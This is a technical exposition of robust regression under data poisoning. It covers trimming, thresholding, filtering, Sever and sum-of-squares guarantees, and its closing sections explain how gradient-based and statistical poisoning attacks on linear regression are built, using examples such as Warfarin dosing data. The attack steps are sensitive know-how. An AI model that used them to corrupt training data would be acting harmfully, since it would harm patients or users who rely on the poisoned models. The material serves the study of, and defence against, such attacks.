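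Adding (10,0) to the running example gives 15 possible pairs of points. Ten pairs contain only clean points and give the line y = x, which fits all five clean points. The other five include the planted point, and with a tolerance of 0.5, none of their lines fits a third point. Each draw therefore finds the right line with probability 2/3, and the probability that five draws all miss it is less than 1 in 200.

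In general, a draw contains only honest points with probability of about (1 − ε)^(d+1), where ε is the corrupt share. The number of draws that gives a chance P of at least one clean sample is

log(1 − P) / log(1 − (1 − ε)^(d+1))

For P = 99% and ε = 20%, a line needs five draws and a model with 20 features needs about 500. At ε = 40%, the 20-feature model needs about 210,000 draws.

Suggala and colleagues class RANSAC among practical heuristics that mostly lack strong guarantees. Its tolerance is an obvious weak spot. If 80 honest doses scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of 0.5 mg and the analyst sets the tolerance at 0.05 mg, only about six of them will lie that close to the true line. An attacker who places 20 points exactly on another line will then usually give that line the most points within the tolerance. A wide tolerance avoids this but lets more planted points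 into the final fit.

### Alternating trimming

LTS can be computed exactly by running OLS on every subset of h points and keeping the best fit, but 100 points with h = 51 give about 10²⁹ subsets. Pitsoulis and Zioutas cite much faster exact algorithms for regression on one feature. Gómez and Neto report that the general problem is hard even to approximate and is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Their 2023 method solved one instance with 500 points and 20 features in ten seconds but could not solve another with 50 points and 4 features within ten minutes. Real datasets were considerably harder than synthetic ones.

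Most software therefore uses an approximation, which repeats two steps:

1. Fit OLS to the points currently kept.
2. Compute the residuals of all N points, including those left out, and keep the h smallest.

Trimming the data is as old as least squares. *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (Bhatia, Jain and Kar, 2015) quotes Legendre's 1805 account, in which he suggests rejecting the equations whose errors are too large to accept and solving again with the rest.

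Neither refitting nor reselecting can increase the sum of the squared residuals of the kept points. Refitting minimises that sum for the current set, and reselecting replaces points that have larger residuals with points that have smaller ones. There are finitely many sets, so the procedure converges, though perhaps not to the best set.

In this example, an attacker adds (4,0) to the five clean points, and the procedure starts from the OLS fit to all six and keeps the five with the smallest residuals. The planted point has the largest residual, 2.5, so the procedure discards it. Refitting gives y = x, and further rounds do not change the fit.

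When the planted point is (10,0), the largest residual belongs to (4,4), as the discussion of masking showed. The procedure discards that clean point and refits, which gives y = 1.47 − 0.08x. On the new line, (4,4) has a residual of 2.9 and the planted point has one of only 0.6, so the procedure discards (4,4) again in every later round. The sum of squares over the five kept points is 6.4, whereas the global optimum, y = x, has a sum of zero. Keeping only four points doesn't help, because the procedure then discards (0,0) and (4,4) and stops at y = 2.3 − 0.2x.

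| Method | Fit with (4,0) added | Fit with (10,0) added |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.5 + 0.5x | 1.84 − 0.05x |
| Huber, k = 1.5 | 0.3 + 0.7x | 1.82 − 0.08x |
| LAD | x | 2.5 − 0.25x |
| LMS or LTS, solved exactly | x | x |
| Alternating trimming from the OLS fit, h = 5 | x | 1.47 − 0.08x |

The methods in the two bottom rows have the same objective and differ only in how they search for its minimum. LTS has a breakdown point of 50%, but alternating trimming started from the OLS fit does not provide that protection. A set of points is a local minimum if neither step can reduce the sum from there, and an attacker can try to place his points so that the search ends in a bad local minimum.

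Starting many times from small random samples helps. In the example, any start from two clean points leads to y = x. But the number of starts needed to find a clean sample grows as it does for RANSAC. Another fix is to judge each point by how much deleting it would reduce the sum of squares, which is the quantity Pitsoulis and Zioutas compare with their penalty. For the OLS fit to all six points, deleting (10,0) reduces the sum by 13.2 and deleting (4,4) reduces it by 6.8, so this test correctly picks (10,0). Groups of nearly identical leverage points can still mask one another, so Pitsoulis and Zioutas lower the penalty for deleting such points.

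An LTS fit can also be badly wrong without breaking down. In *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression*, Zuo and Zuo (2022) drew seven points from a strongly correlated distribution and corrupted two, the most LTS tolerates at that sample size. The line from a standard LTS program in R changed drastically and coincided with the OLS line. This is weak evidence because the example is tiny, Zuo and Zuo are promoting a rival estimator, and they attribute the match with OLS to the program.

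### Hard thresholding when only the responses are corrupt

Bhatia and colleagues asked when alternating trimming provably works. Their algorithm, TORRENT, starts with all the points, then alternates between fitting OLS to the current set and keeping the (1 − β)N points with the smallest residuals, a step they call hard thresholding. The trimmed share β must be at least the corrupt share ε. They assume that the attacker corrupts only responses, but sees the features, the true weights and the noise before deciding which responses to change and by how much.

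Their main condition limits how much any small group of points can matter. For a group of points, add up the squares of their feature values along some direction. Let Λ be the largest such total for any group of βN points and any direction, and λ the smallest for any group of (1 − β)N points. If, after a suitable linear rescaling of the features,

(1 + √2)Λ < λ

and there is no ordinary noise, TORRENT converges to the exact true weights, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

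This condition excludes the position where trimming failed above. It implies that every point's leverage relative to the others (h in the previous section's update formula) is below 1/(1 + √2), or about 0.41. That leverage is 6.6 at x = 10 and 0.6 at x = 4. Both values are too high, but trimming succeeded at x = 4, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

For normally distributed features, the proof holds when the corrupt share of the data is below 1/65, or about 1.5%. When the responses also contain ordinary noise, the error bound is proportional to the size of the noise and does not shrink to zero as the amount of data grows.

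In one set of high-dimensional experiments, a variant of TORRENT recovered the weights with up to 70% of the responses corrupt, a far better result than the theorem guarantees. But Bhatia and colleagues chose the corrupt points at random and drew the corruptions from a uniform distribution, so the experiments are weak evidence of how TORRENT would perform against the adaptive attacker in the theorem. TORRENT also became more accurate as the corruptions grew larger, because larger ones are easier to detect. An attacker who knows this would keep his changes moderate.

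Against an adaptive attacker, no algorithm can guarantee recovery of the true weights once half the responses are corrupt. Bhatia and colleagues describe an attack that replaces the true weights w with false weights v in half the data by adding xᵢᵀ(v − w) to those responses. Half the points then fit w perfectly and the other half fit v, so the analyst cannot tell from the data which half is corrupt. In a small sample, corrupting fewer than half the responses may be enough. Suppose five points lie on y = x, and the attacker changes (0,0) to (0,4) and (4,4) to (4,0). Three points now lie on y = x and three on y = 4 − x, since (2,2) is on both lines.

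The attack requires the attacker to fit each false amount to that patient's features. An oblivious attacker cannot do this, so his points fall on a rival line only by chance. In the balance equation for LAD, a badly corrupted point contributes its feature vector with a plus or minus sign, depending on the direction of the corruption. If the signs are unrelated to the features and the features are centred on zero, these contributions largely cancel in a big dataset, and the uncorrupted points determine the weights.

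Convex losses can therefore do very well against oblivious corruption. Suggala and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis by Tsakonas and co-authors in which Huber's method tolerates any fixed share of corrupt responses below 100%, given enough data. But the same method has a breakdown point of zero when an attacker can choose one record's features.

Trimming a fixed share of points does not always do as well. Suggala and colleagues construct a case with one normally distributed feature, a true slope of zero and no noise, in which the attacker increases 80% of the responses by 1. A wrong slope w fits the corrupted points whose feature value is near 1/w. TORRENT keeps those points, refits and gets the same slope again. From some starting values, its estimate stayed wrong even with a million points.

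Their algorithm, AdaCRR, sets the cutoff from the residuals. In each round it sorts the absolute residuals into bins of equal width and finds the first bin that holds few points. It keeps all points below that bin and discards those above. For points inside the bin, it compares each residual with the bin's midpoint plus a small random amount, which helps the search escape bad sets. Then it runs OLS on the kept points and repeats with narrower bins. The proof assumes normally distributed features and a fresh batch of data in each round.

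The tolerated share is 1 − c/log log N for some constant c, and the error shrinks towards zero as the data grow. This share approaches 100% extremely slowly as N grows. For a million records, log log N is only about 2.6, so "nearly all" describes the limit better than any real dataset. A different setting of the algorithm replaces log log N with log N, which is about 13.8 for a million records, but makes the error somewhat larger. The analyst also needs a rough estimate of the noise level, which Suggala and colleagues admit can be difficult to obtain.

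Their model has no intercept either. If a faulty machine adds 1 mg to the dose in 80% of a clinic's records, a model with an intercept can fit the faulty records by predicting 1 mg more for everyone, and no one can tell from the data alone that most of the records are wrong.

Such vanishing errors are impossible when the attacker sees the data before choosing which responses to falsify, as the previous section explained. All these guarantees for thresholding also assume genuine features, so they do not cover the usual poisoning attack, in which the attacker adds whole records and can choose their features.

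## What can be guaranteed when inputs and responses are both corrupted

For attackers who make up whole records, theorists usually assume strong contamination, in which the attacker can replace any fraction ε of the N records. A guarantee against this attacker also holds against a weaker one who can only add records.

The analyst wants a limit on the damage that holds whatever the attacker does. A natural measure of damage is the root-mean-square gap, over clean patients, between the fitted model's predictions and those of the best linear model. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, this gap is the distance between the two weight vectors, and the square of the gap is the rise in MSE. A useful limit depends on ε and the noise level σ, but does not grow with the number of features d.

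### Why extra features help the attacker

With 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an honest patient's feature vector has a typical length of √100 = 10. The attacker adds fake patients who are one standard deviation above average on every feature. Each of their values is ordinary and their vectors also have length 10, so they pass checks on single features and on distance from the centre.

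The planted patients stand out only along the diagonal, the direction in which all the features rise together. Along it, honest patients have a standard deviation of 1, while every planted patient has a value of 10. If planted patients make up 10% of the data, they move the average along the diagonal by 1. In general they move it by ε√d, where ε is the fraction of planted patients and d is the number of features. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) reports that most natural algorithms have an error that grows with d.

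The defender can use the same fact. The average squared position along the diagonal is now 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, when it should be 1. Standard software quickly finds the direction in which a dataset varies most (the leading eigenvector of its covariance matrix), so the defender doesn't have to guess it.

### Why some error is unavoidable

No method can remove all the damage, because two different true models can produce the same contaminated data. Suppose models A and B have one standardised feature x, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and slopes that differ by Δ.

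1. For a patient with feature x, the two models give bell curves for the response whose centres are Δ|x| apart. For small Δ, the curves disagree on a share of about Δ|x|/(σ√(2π)) of the probability.
2. The average of |x| is √(2/π), so over all patients the models disagree on a share of Δ/(πσ).
3. If A is true and ε equals that share, the attacker can replace the surplus records with the missing ones, and the data then look like clean data from B.
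4. The analyst cannot tell whether B is true and nobody attacked, or A is true and somebody did. Any estimate is wrong by at least Δ/2 in one of the two cases.

Setting ε = Δ/(πσ) gives a difference between the slopes of Δ = πεσ. With 5% corruption and noise of 0.5 mg, this is about 0.08 mg per standard deviation of the feature. The formula does not depend on the number of records, so more data cannot reduce the difference.

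The floor is higher when the clean features have heavy tails. Theorists describe the tails by a bound on the k-th moment. For k = 4, the average fourth power of the features in every direction must be at most a constant times the square of their variance. The constant is 3 for a bell curve. Under such a bound, a share ε of genuine patients can lie about ε^(−1/k) standard deviations from the centre, or 3.2 for k = 4 and ε = 1%.

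An attacker can replace exactly those patients, and the analyst then knows nothing about their responses. If their responses all deviated from the line by σ in one direction, they would have shifted the best fit by about share × distance × deviation, or ε^(1−1/k)σ. If their deviations also had heavy tails, the shift could reach ε^(1−2/k)σ. For k = 4 and ε = 1%, the two shifts are about 3% and 10% of σ.

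Bakshi and Prasad (2020), in *Robust Linear Regression*, give both rates as lower bounds. They state the first even for noise independent of the features, but that claim seems too strong. Independence rules out a one-sided deviation among extreme patients, so a rival slope also changes the responses of ordinary patients. The attacker must disguise all those changes and can therefore hide a gap only of order εσ, as in the bell-curve case.

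Bakshi and Prasad prove that under a variance bound alone, no estimator's error shrinks to zero with the corrupted fraction ε, even if the clean points lie exactly on a line. For example, suppose a feature is 0 for 99% of patients and +10 or −10 for the rest, so its variance is 1. An attacker who controls 1% of the records can replace those of all the patients with nonzero values, who are the only ones that carry information about the slope.

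### Filtering the inputs before a robust fit

Huber's loss failed in the previous section because it limits the influence of a residual but not that of a feature. Pensia and colleagues deal with the features first and then use the classical method:

1. Pair up the records at random, subtract one of each pair from the other and divide by √2. The differences follow the same slopes, and their noise is symmetric.
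2. Find the direction in which the features vary most, ignoring the responses.
3. If the variance there is too large, delete points at random, with a higher chance for points further out in that direction. Then return to step 2.
4. When no direction has too much variance, fit Huber regression to the remaining points.

In the example with 100 features, the planted patients account for 10 of the 10.9 units of squared position along the diagonal. If the chance of deletion is proportional to a point's squared position, the filter deletes about eleven planted patients for every honest one.

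The final fit is then safe, as a short calculation shows. Let γ be the cap in Huber's loss, since k now denotes a moment, and let U be the largest average squared position left in any direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the positions of εN points along any direction is at most N√(εU) in absolute value. Each residual counts for at most γ, so the planted points contribute at most γN√(εU) to the balance equation. Moving the fit by a distance t changes the honest points' contribution by about Nt, so the planted points can move the fit by roughly γ√(εU), however large d is.

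If the analyst knows the clean covariance, a stricter filter can require the variance in every direction to be within about ε^(1−2/k) of its true value, which limits the planted points' contribution to the variance to about that amount. The same inequality then gives a bound of √(ε × ε^(1−2/k)) = ε^(1−1/k), or ε^(3/4) for k = 4. If the analyst knows the covariance only to within a constant factor, the bound stays at √ε. Pensia and colleagues cite evidence that this gap is real. Among algorithms that use the data only through averages, efficient ones need about d² records to beat √ε when the covariance is unknown.

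In the example with five points on y = x, the planted point (10,0) accounts for 64 of the 74 units of squared distance from the clean centre at x = 2. The filter will therefore probably delete it, and Huber's method then returns y = x. But the filter uses only the inputs, so it would probably also delete a genuine point at (10,10), or the clinic's record of its only very heavy patient.

Pensia and colleagues also apply the filter before LTS and LAD. For LTS, computed by alternating trimming, the error from corruption is of order ε^(1/2−1/m)σ if the noise has a bounded m-th moment. That is ε^(1/4)σ for m = 4, and for m = 2 it does not shrink with ε at all. They do not know whether this comes from the method or from their proof. For LAD, the bound is a constant times the average size of the noise, and it does not shrink with smaller ε or more records. But LAD needs no cap or trimming share,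 so they recommend it as a starting point for the other two.

A further step improves either fit. For an initial estimate w₁, compute the vector

w₁ + (yᵢ − xᵢᵀw₁)xᵢ

for every record. Over clean data with uncorrelated, standardised features, these vectors average to the true weights. Averaging them with a robust method, which again filters the direction of greatest variance, brings the error from corruption down to √ε σ.

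The simulations used 200 records and 40 features, with a true weight vector of length 1. The simulated attack changed 20 responses to 200 and, in ten of those records, also set every feature to 10. Over 50,000 runs, the error of OLS ranged from 18 to 150, and the error of unfiltered LTS was as high as 16. Deleting 30 points with the filter clearly improved both LTS and Huber regression. These planted points are crude, though. A real attacker would choose positions that the filter can barely detect, which the theorem covers but the simulations did not test.

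### Filtering by gradients

Sever looks for planted points after the fit. Squared loss pulls the weights towards each point with a force proportional to rᵢxᵢ, the residual times the feature vector. Up to sign, this is the point's gradient. At the OLS solution the gradients add up to zero, so planted points that have moved the line must be pulling against the honest ones. If they do so strongly and in a common direction, the gradients vary unusually along it. The algorithm works as follows:

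1. Fit the model as usual, for example by OLS.
2. Compute each point's gradient and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most, and score each point by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
4. If the total score is no larger than clean data would produce, stop and return the fit.
5. Otherwise draw a threshold uniformly between 0 and the highest score, delete every point at or above it, and start again.

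Using a random threshold, the algorithm deletes each point with a probability proportional to its score. If planted points account for most of the total score, it deletes more planted points than honest ones on average.

When the attacker added (10,0) to the five clean points, residual trimming discarded the clean point (4,4) because its OLS residual was larger than the planted point's. Scores based on gradients reverse this order because they also depend on a point's position. The planted point scores about 174 and (4,4) about 95, while the other four points total 18. Sever always deletes the highest-scoring point, so it removes the planted point in the first round. It may remove one or two clean points in the same round, but the refit almost always gives y = x.

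Planting (10,0) twice defeats this. The two copies hold the line down together, so each scores about 50, while (4,4) scores 109. But two points out of seven is a poisoning rate of 29%, and the theory covers only small ε.

Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that the clean gradients have a standard deviation of at most s in every direction, for all weights the analyst allows. With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns weights at which the average gradient over the clean distribution is at most of order s√ε. If the loss also curves upwards at a rate of at least ξ, the excess loss is of order εs²/ξ, and neither expression contains d. Squared loss meets this curvature condition when no combination of features is nearly constant.

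In regression, s grows with the range of weights the analyst allows as well as with the noise level, because a clean point's gradient at the wrong weights includes the prediction error those weights cause. Pensia and colleagues call the resulting rates suboptimal for linear regression. Sever's advantages are that it also works with classifiers and neural networks, and that it is fast, since each round adds only the search for one direction to an ordinary fit. The next sections cover how it performs against stealthy poisoning.

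### Sum-of-squares methods

A third approach starts from an algorithm that is too slow to run in practice. The algorithm searches over every way of keeping (1 − ε)N records and altering the rest, and accepts a candidate dataset if its features satisfy the moment bound. Any accepted dataset has at least a 1 − 2ε fraction of its records in common with the clean one. Because both datasets satisfy the moment bound, the records that differ can't change the fit much, so the best fits to the two datasets must be close.

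The search conditions are all polynomial equations and inequalities. Sum-of-squares methods replace the exact search with a convex problem whose solution only has to satisfy those consequences of the conditions that have short algebraic proofs. If there is such a proof that the two fits are close, it also applies to the convex problem's solution.

Klivans, Kothari and Meka applied this idea to regression in 2018. Bakshi and Prasad report that this method's excess MSE was proportional to ε^(1−2/k), or √ε for k = 4. They reduce it to ε^(2−2/k), or ε^(3/2) for k = 4, when the noise is independent of the features. A short algebraic proof cannot use independence directly, so they replace it with inequalities between the moments of the noise and those of the features. Without these inequalities, the excess MSE is proportional to ε^(2−4/k), or ε for k = 4.

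The method needs about (d log d)^(O(k)) records, which is about 13 million for 20 features and k = 4, even if the hidden constant in the exponent is 1. These results show what an efficient algorithm can achieve in principle, but a clinic could not use them.

The table gives each error as a distance between weight vectors, for standardised features, and omits constants. The filtered fits and Sever also have a sampling error that shrinks as N grows.

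| Method | Assumptions about clean data | Error from corruption | Records needed | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Huber (Pensia and colleagues) | k ≥ 4 moments, known covariance, independent noise | ε^(1−1/k) σ | d log d | Filter, then a convex fit |
| Filtered Huber, covariance known only roughly | 4 moments, independent noise | √ε σ | d log d | Same |
| Filtered LTS | As in the first row, plus m noise moments | ε^(1/2−1/m) σ | d log d | Filter, then alternating trimming |
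| Filtered LAD | 4 moments, known covariance, finite average noise | Average noise size, for any small ε | d log d | Filter, then a convex fit |
| Sever (Diakonikolas and colleagues) | Gradient spread at most s | √ε s | d/ε, times a logarithm | Repeated ordinary fits |
| Sum of squares (Bakshi and Prasad) | k moments with short proofs, noise roughly independent | ε^(1−1/k) σ | (d log d)^(O(k)) | N^(O(k)) |
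| Sum of squares, any noise | k moments with short proofs | ε^(1−2/k) σ | (d log d)^(O(k)) | N^(O(k)) |

The sampling error of the filtered Huber fit is about √(d log d / N) σ. With 20 features, k = 4 and ε = 1%, this is smaller than the error from corruption only when N exceeds about 60,000, ignoring constants. At a clinic with 500 patients, sampling error may therefore affect this fit more than an attacker who corrupts 1% of the data.

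### Results from 2023 to 2026

Much of the later work, which Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi survey in an appendix, aims for better rates under narrower assumptions. They credit a 2023 algorithm by Diakonikolas and co-authors with an error of order ε in nearly linear time, from about d/ε² records. The algorithm requires features that follow a standard bell curve and an attacker limited to Huber's random mixture. They also report an error of order √(sε) for models with only s nonzero weights, from a 2026 method by Maurya, Barik and Honorio.

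They list the filtered Huber fit's error from corruption as √ε under known covariance and four moments, but Pensia and colleagues prove a smaller error of ε^(3/4) in that case and √ε when the covariance is uncertain. At ε = 1%, √ε is about three times as large as ε^(3/4).

In the time-dependent systems that Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi study, each reading is the response to the previous one and a feature for the next, so one corrupt reading spoils two records. The readings also depend on each other, which undermines the usual proofs for iterative filtering, so they drop any pair of successive readings that contains a value above a fixed limit. For n measured variables, their bound on the squared error summed over all n equations includes a term of about nε, which corresponds to an error of about √ε per equation. They expect that an error of about ε per equation is possible. At 10% random contamination,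 their most accurate estimator was a relaxed form of trimming for which they have no such bound.

All these bounds assume a linear model, in which honest points across the whole input range help determine the same few coefficients. A nonparametric method that estimates a free-form curve from nearby points lacks this protection. Suppose it estimates the dose at each body weight from the 50 nearest of 1,000 patients. An attacker who controls 5% of the records can place all 50 of them at one body weight and outnumber the honest patients there. Robust averaging within each neighbourhood cannot help when most of the records in it are corrupted. Limiting how steeply the curve can rise or fall can help, because patients at neighbouring body weights then constrain the estimate.

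### Which assumptions an analyst can check

The analyst cannot estimate ε from the data, because in the argument with models A and B the same dataset arises with ε = 0 and with ε at its maximum. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi assume that the number of corrupt readings is known, and cite several other papers that do the same. Pensia and colleagues point out that the filtered fits need only an upper limit. A clinic might get one from its access records, for instance if outside devices supplied 3% of its data. A generous limit is safe, but it makes the filter delete more of the honest patients and weakens the guarantee.

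It is also impossible to check whether most of the data are clean, for the symmetry reason that Bhatia and colleagues gave. The theorems require much more than a clean majority. They hold for ε below "a sufficiently small constant" whose value is not calculated, so nobody can tell from the statements alone whether 5% is small enough.

Moment bounds describe the clean distribution, but the evidence about its tails lies in the rare, extreme records that an attacker would replace first. Pensia and colleagues note that their filter requires a known limit on the fourth-moment constant. An analyst has to take that limit from outside knowledge, such as national statistics on body weight. A trusted sample of features without responses would be more useful, because the analyst could also estimate the clean covariance from it. Hospitals often know the weight and age of many patients without knowing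 their correct dose.

The cap γ has to match the noise level. On clean data, the analyst can estimate the noise from one half of the records and fit the model to the other half. An attacker who sees both halves can coordinate the corrupted points across them, so the usual proof fails. Pensia and colleagues suggest trying a range of caps instead, which gives a slightly weaker guarantee.

After filtering, the analyst can easily compute U, the largest remaining variance in any direction, used in the calculation above. A small U limits how strongly any group of εN points can pull on the Huber fit, whether or not they are corrupted. It does not show that the honest points still vary enough to determine the weights. That condition is much harder to verify because it must be checked for every possible subset.

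### When most of the data are corrupt

When the share α of uncorrupted records is half or less, no method can always identify the right model. For example, if α = 20%, an attacker can arrange the other 80% of the records in four groups, each of which fits a different false line as well as the uncorrupted records fit the true one, so the analyst has five equally good candidates.

The goal of list-decodable regression is therefore a short list of models, at least one of which is close to the truth. The example shows that the list must sometimes contain at least 1/α models. Bakshi and Prasad describe sum-of-squares algorithms as the state of the art for such problems in 2020.

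Moment bounds alone are not enough to keep the list short. Suppose each feature is the answer to a yes-or-no question, coded 1 or 0, and all answers and responses are independent coin tosses. For any question, the rule "the response equals this answer" fits half of the records exactly, and the patients in that half look like a random sample of all patients. With α = 50%, each of these rules could be the true one, so 20 questions give 20 possible rules and 200 questions give 200. A short list is possible only if the uncorrupted features do not concentrate on a single value in any direction. Bell-curve features meet this condition, but many medical records do not.

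To choose from the list, the analyst needs some information the attacker did not touch. A few trusted records can be enough. If a clinic has five candidate models that recommend very different doses, the clinic can itself verify the correct doses for ten patients and keep the model that predicts those doses best. Ten records would be far too few to fit a model with 20 features from scratch.

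## How poisoning attacks on regression are constructed

The guarantees in the previous section limit the harm from the worst possible planted points, but an attacker still has to find points that do serious harm. For a single point and an OLS fit, the attacker can find them with the earlier update formula. Suppose the attacker adds one point to the five clean points on y = x and must keep both of its coordinates between 0 and 4. The damage is greatest at the corners (4,0) and (0,4).

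Real attackers may plant dozens of points, and the effect of each depends on where the others are. Ten points on a 100 by 100 grid can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, which is too many to try. The main published attacks start from plausible points and improve them step by step.

### The bilevel problem

The attacker's task has two lines:

maximise W(V, θ̂) over the planted points P

where θ̂ minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

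In the first line, the attacker chooses the planted points P, within the range allowed to him, to maximize the damage W. W is usually the fitted model's MSE on V, a set of unpoisoned records. In the second line, the analyst runs her usual regression on the clean data D and the planted points together, without knowing which are which. L is her training loss, including any penalty on the weights. Mathematicians call this kind of nested problem bilevel.

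The contents of V determine the kind of attack. If V is a sample of all patients, the attacker aims for general damage. If V contains only patients over eighty, the same method produces an integrity attack, although nothing in W then requires the attacker to leave other patients' doses unchanged. An attacker who cannot see D uses his own similar data instead in the second line.

### Following the gradient

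To improve a planted point, the attacker needs to know how the damage changes when the point moves slightly. W depends on the point only through θ̂, the result of the analyst's fit, so measuring this change directly would require refitting the model for every trial movement. Jagielski and colleagues avoid this by replacing the fit with the condition that its solution satisfies.

For OLS, that condition is the set of normal equations. As before, let xᵢ be a record's features with a leading 1. Over all N records, planted ones included,

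Σ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)xᵢ = 0

The sum must still be zero after a planted point moves, so θ must change to cancel the move's effect on the sum. A small change dθ in θ changes the sum by −S dθ, where S is the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all N records.

Now let the planted point have features x_c, response y_c and residual r_c. Raising y_c by one unit adds x_c to the sum, so

∂θ/∂y_c = S⁻¹x_c

Raising its feature j has two effects. The point's residual now acts through a larger feature value, which adds r_c to the entry for feature j. The model's prediction for the point also rises by w_j, which lowers the residual by the same amount. Together they give

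∂θ/∂x_cj = S⁻¹(r_c u_j − w_j x_c)

where u_j has a 1 in the position of feature j and zeros elsewhere.

Finally, the attacker needs to know how the damage W changes with θ. If W is the MSE on m clean records, its gradient with respect to θ is −2/m times the sum of residual × features over those records. By the chain rule, multiplying this gradient by the derivatives above shows how the damage changes when the planted point moves slightly.

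Ridge regression only adds a constant to the diagonal of S for the weights. LASSO leaves S unchanged, because the slope of its penalty is constant, though this holds only as long as no weight reaches or leaves zero. (The formula that Jagielski and colleagues print has an extra factor of 2, which should cancel. It changes the gradient's length but not its direction.)

In the running example, suppose the attacker starts with (3,1). The fit with this point included is y = 0.846x, and the MSE on the clean points is 0.142. The derivative of this MSE is −0.142 with respect to y_c and +0.193 with respect to x_c, so the attacker can increase it by moving the point right and down, towards the best corner, (4,0).

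The full attack repeats this for many points:

1. Copy some training records at random and give them false responses.
2. Fit the model to the clean and planted records.
3. Take each planted point in turn, move it along its gradient for as long as the damage grows, push it back into the permitted range if it has left it, and refit.
4. Stop when a full pass over the planted points hardly changes the damage.

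This search finds a local maximum that depends on the starting point. A planted copy of (2,2) with its response unchanged lies on the clean line. Both derivatives are zero there, so the attacker has no gradient to follow.

### From classifiers to regression

Gradient attacks of this kind began with classifiers. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used one against support vector machines in 2012. In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (2015), Mei and Zhu gave the problem its bilevel form for a broad family of learners and solved it by differentiating the inner problem's optimality conditions. They demonstrated the attack on support vector machines, logistic regression and linear regression.

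In the same year, Xiao and co-authors attacked LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net. They studied these methods as ways to select features for a classifier, using data from malicious and harmless PDF files. Jagielski and colleagues adapted that attack to numerical responses and used it as their baseline. They claim to be the first to consider poisoning linear regression, which is too strong because Mei and Zhu, whose paper they cite, had already experimented with it. Jagielski and colleagues added attacks that exploit a continuous response, an attack that needs much less computation, and a systematic comparison.

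If the attacker keeps the response fixed, as the attacks on classifiers did with the label, he can move the point (3,1) right to (4,1) but not down, which raises the MSE on the clean points to 0.42. If he can also change the response, he can move the point to (4,0) and raise the MSE to 0.75. An attacker who starts at (3,0) reaches (4,0) by changing only the feature, so the response can reach the edge of its range through either optimisation or a good initial guess.

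Jagielski and colleagues varied the initial response of each poisoning record, whether the attack could change that response, and the records on which the attacker measures damage. With all values scaled to between 0 and 1, they set the initial response to either 1 − y, where y is the copied record's true response, or 1 − y rounded to 0 or 1. They measured damage as either the regularised loss on the clean training records or the MSE on a separate validation set. Their baseline starts from 1 − y, changes only the features and measures damage on the training records.

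The results for LASSO on house prices show how much these choices matter:

| Initial response | What moves | Damage measured on | MSE at 12% poison | MSE at 16% | MSE at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − y (baseline) | Features | Training records | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.054 |
| 1 − y, rounded | Features | Training records | 0.080 | 0.145 | 0.172 |
| 1 − y | Features and response | Training records | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.052 |
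| 1 − y, rounded | Features and response | Training records | 0.080 | 0.145 | 0.172 |
| 1 − y | Features and response | Validation records | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.369 |

The last attack does 6.83 times as much damage as the baseline at 20% poisoning. Jagielski and colleagues highlight this figure, although the ratio is nearly 11 at 12% poisoning. They credit much of the improvement to optimising the response, but the table doesn't clearly support this. Optimising the response made almost no difference at 20% when the attacker measured damage on the training records, and the table has no row for the validation objective with a fixed response. Rounding the initial response, with no other change, tripled the damage. An extreme response evidently helps, but how the attacker arrives at it seems to matter less.

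Rounding probably helps because 1 − y barely changes the response for an average house. A response of 0.45 becomes 0.55, whereas rounding turns it into 1. Using the validation set plausibly helps because, with 275 features and fewer than 500 training records, a LASSO model can fit the training records fairly well and still predict new houses badly, so loss on the training records is a poor measure of the attack's harm.

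An MSE of 0.369 is very high for responses between 0 and 1, because predicting 0.5 for every house would give an MSE of at most 0.25. The poisoned model does worse than that constant guess, and anyone who checked it against a few real sales would notice.

### A cheaper statistical attack

The gradient attack needs the learning algorithm and a good deal of computing. Jagielski and colleagues noticed that its planted points tended to end up near the corners of the permitted range, as in the running example, and designed a faster attack around that. Its steps are:

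1. Estimate the mean and covariance of the training data.
2. Draw random points from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
3. Round every feature to 0 or 1.
4. Ask the model for its prediction at each point, and set the response to whichever of 0 and 1 is further away.

For example, if the model predicts 0.3 at some corner, the attacker plants a response of 1. He needs only enough training records to estimate the mean and covariance, and he does not need to know which regression method the analyst uses. But he needs query access to a fitted model, so the attack suits a system that its owner has already deployed and will later refit with new data.

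Jagielski and colleagues describe the planted points as similar to the training data because the two share a mean and covariance. That is true only before the rounding in step 3, which gives every feature an extreme value. These values are less conspicuous in their datasets because many features are yes-or-no codes for categories, which are always 0 or 1. However, rounding each code separately can put one house in two neighbourhoods at once, which a simple consistency check would catch.

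### The 2018 experiments

The experiments used three public datasets. The first, used to predict doses of the blood thinner Warfarin, covers 5,700 patients and has 167 features after categories were converted into yes-or-no codes. The second, used to predict interest rates, has 887,383 Lending Club loans and 89 features. The third, used to predict house prices, has 1,460 sales and 275 features. To compare the attacks on equal terms, Jagielski and colleagues took 1,400 records from each dataset and split them evenly into training, validation and test sets. That leaves about 467 training records, so a poisoning rate of 20% means adding about 117 poisoned records. They tried rates from 4% to 20% and averaged the results over five runs.

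Their strongest result was a test MSE 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model, but they do not say which dataset it came from. Such ratios depend heavily on the clean error, since the same increase in MSE gives a much larger ratio when the clean error is close to zero. All the attacks had less effect on the loan data, which a linear model fits badly even without poisoning. For LASSO at 20% poisoning, the best gradient attack gave an MSE of 0.038, compared with 0.027 for the baseline.

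"Best" here means the variant that did the most damage for each combination of model and dataset. In five of the six combinations reported, the best variant started from rounded responses, and in five it changed both the features and the response. The training and validation objectives were each best in three combinations. An attacker who chose one variant in advance would therefore sometimes do less damage than the figures for the best variants suggest.

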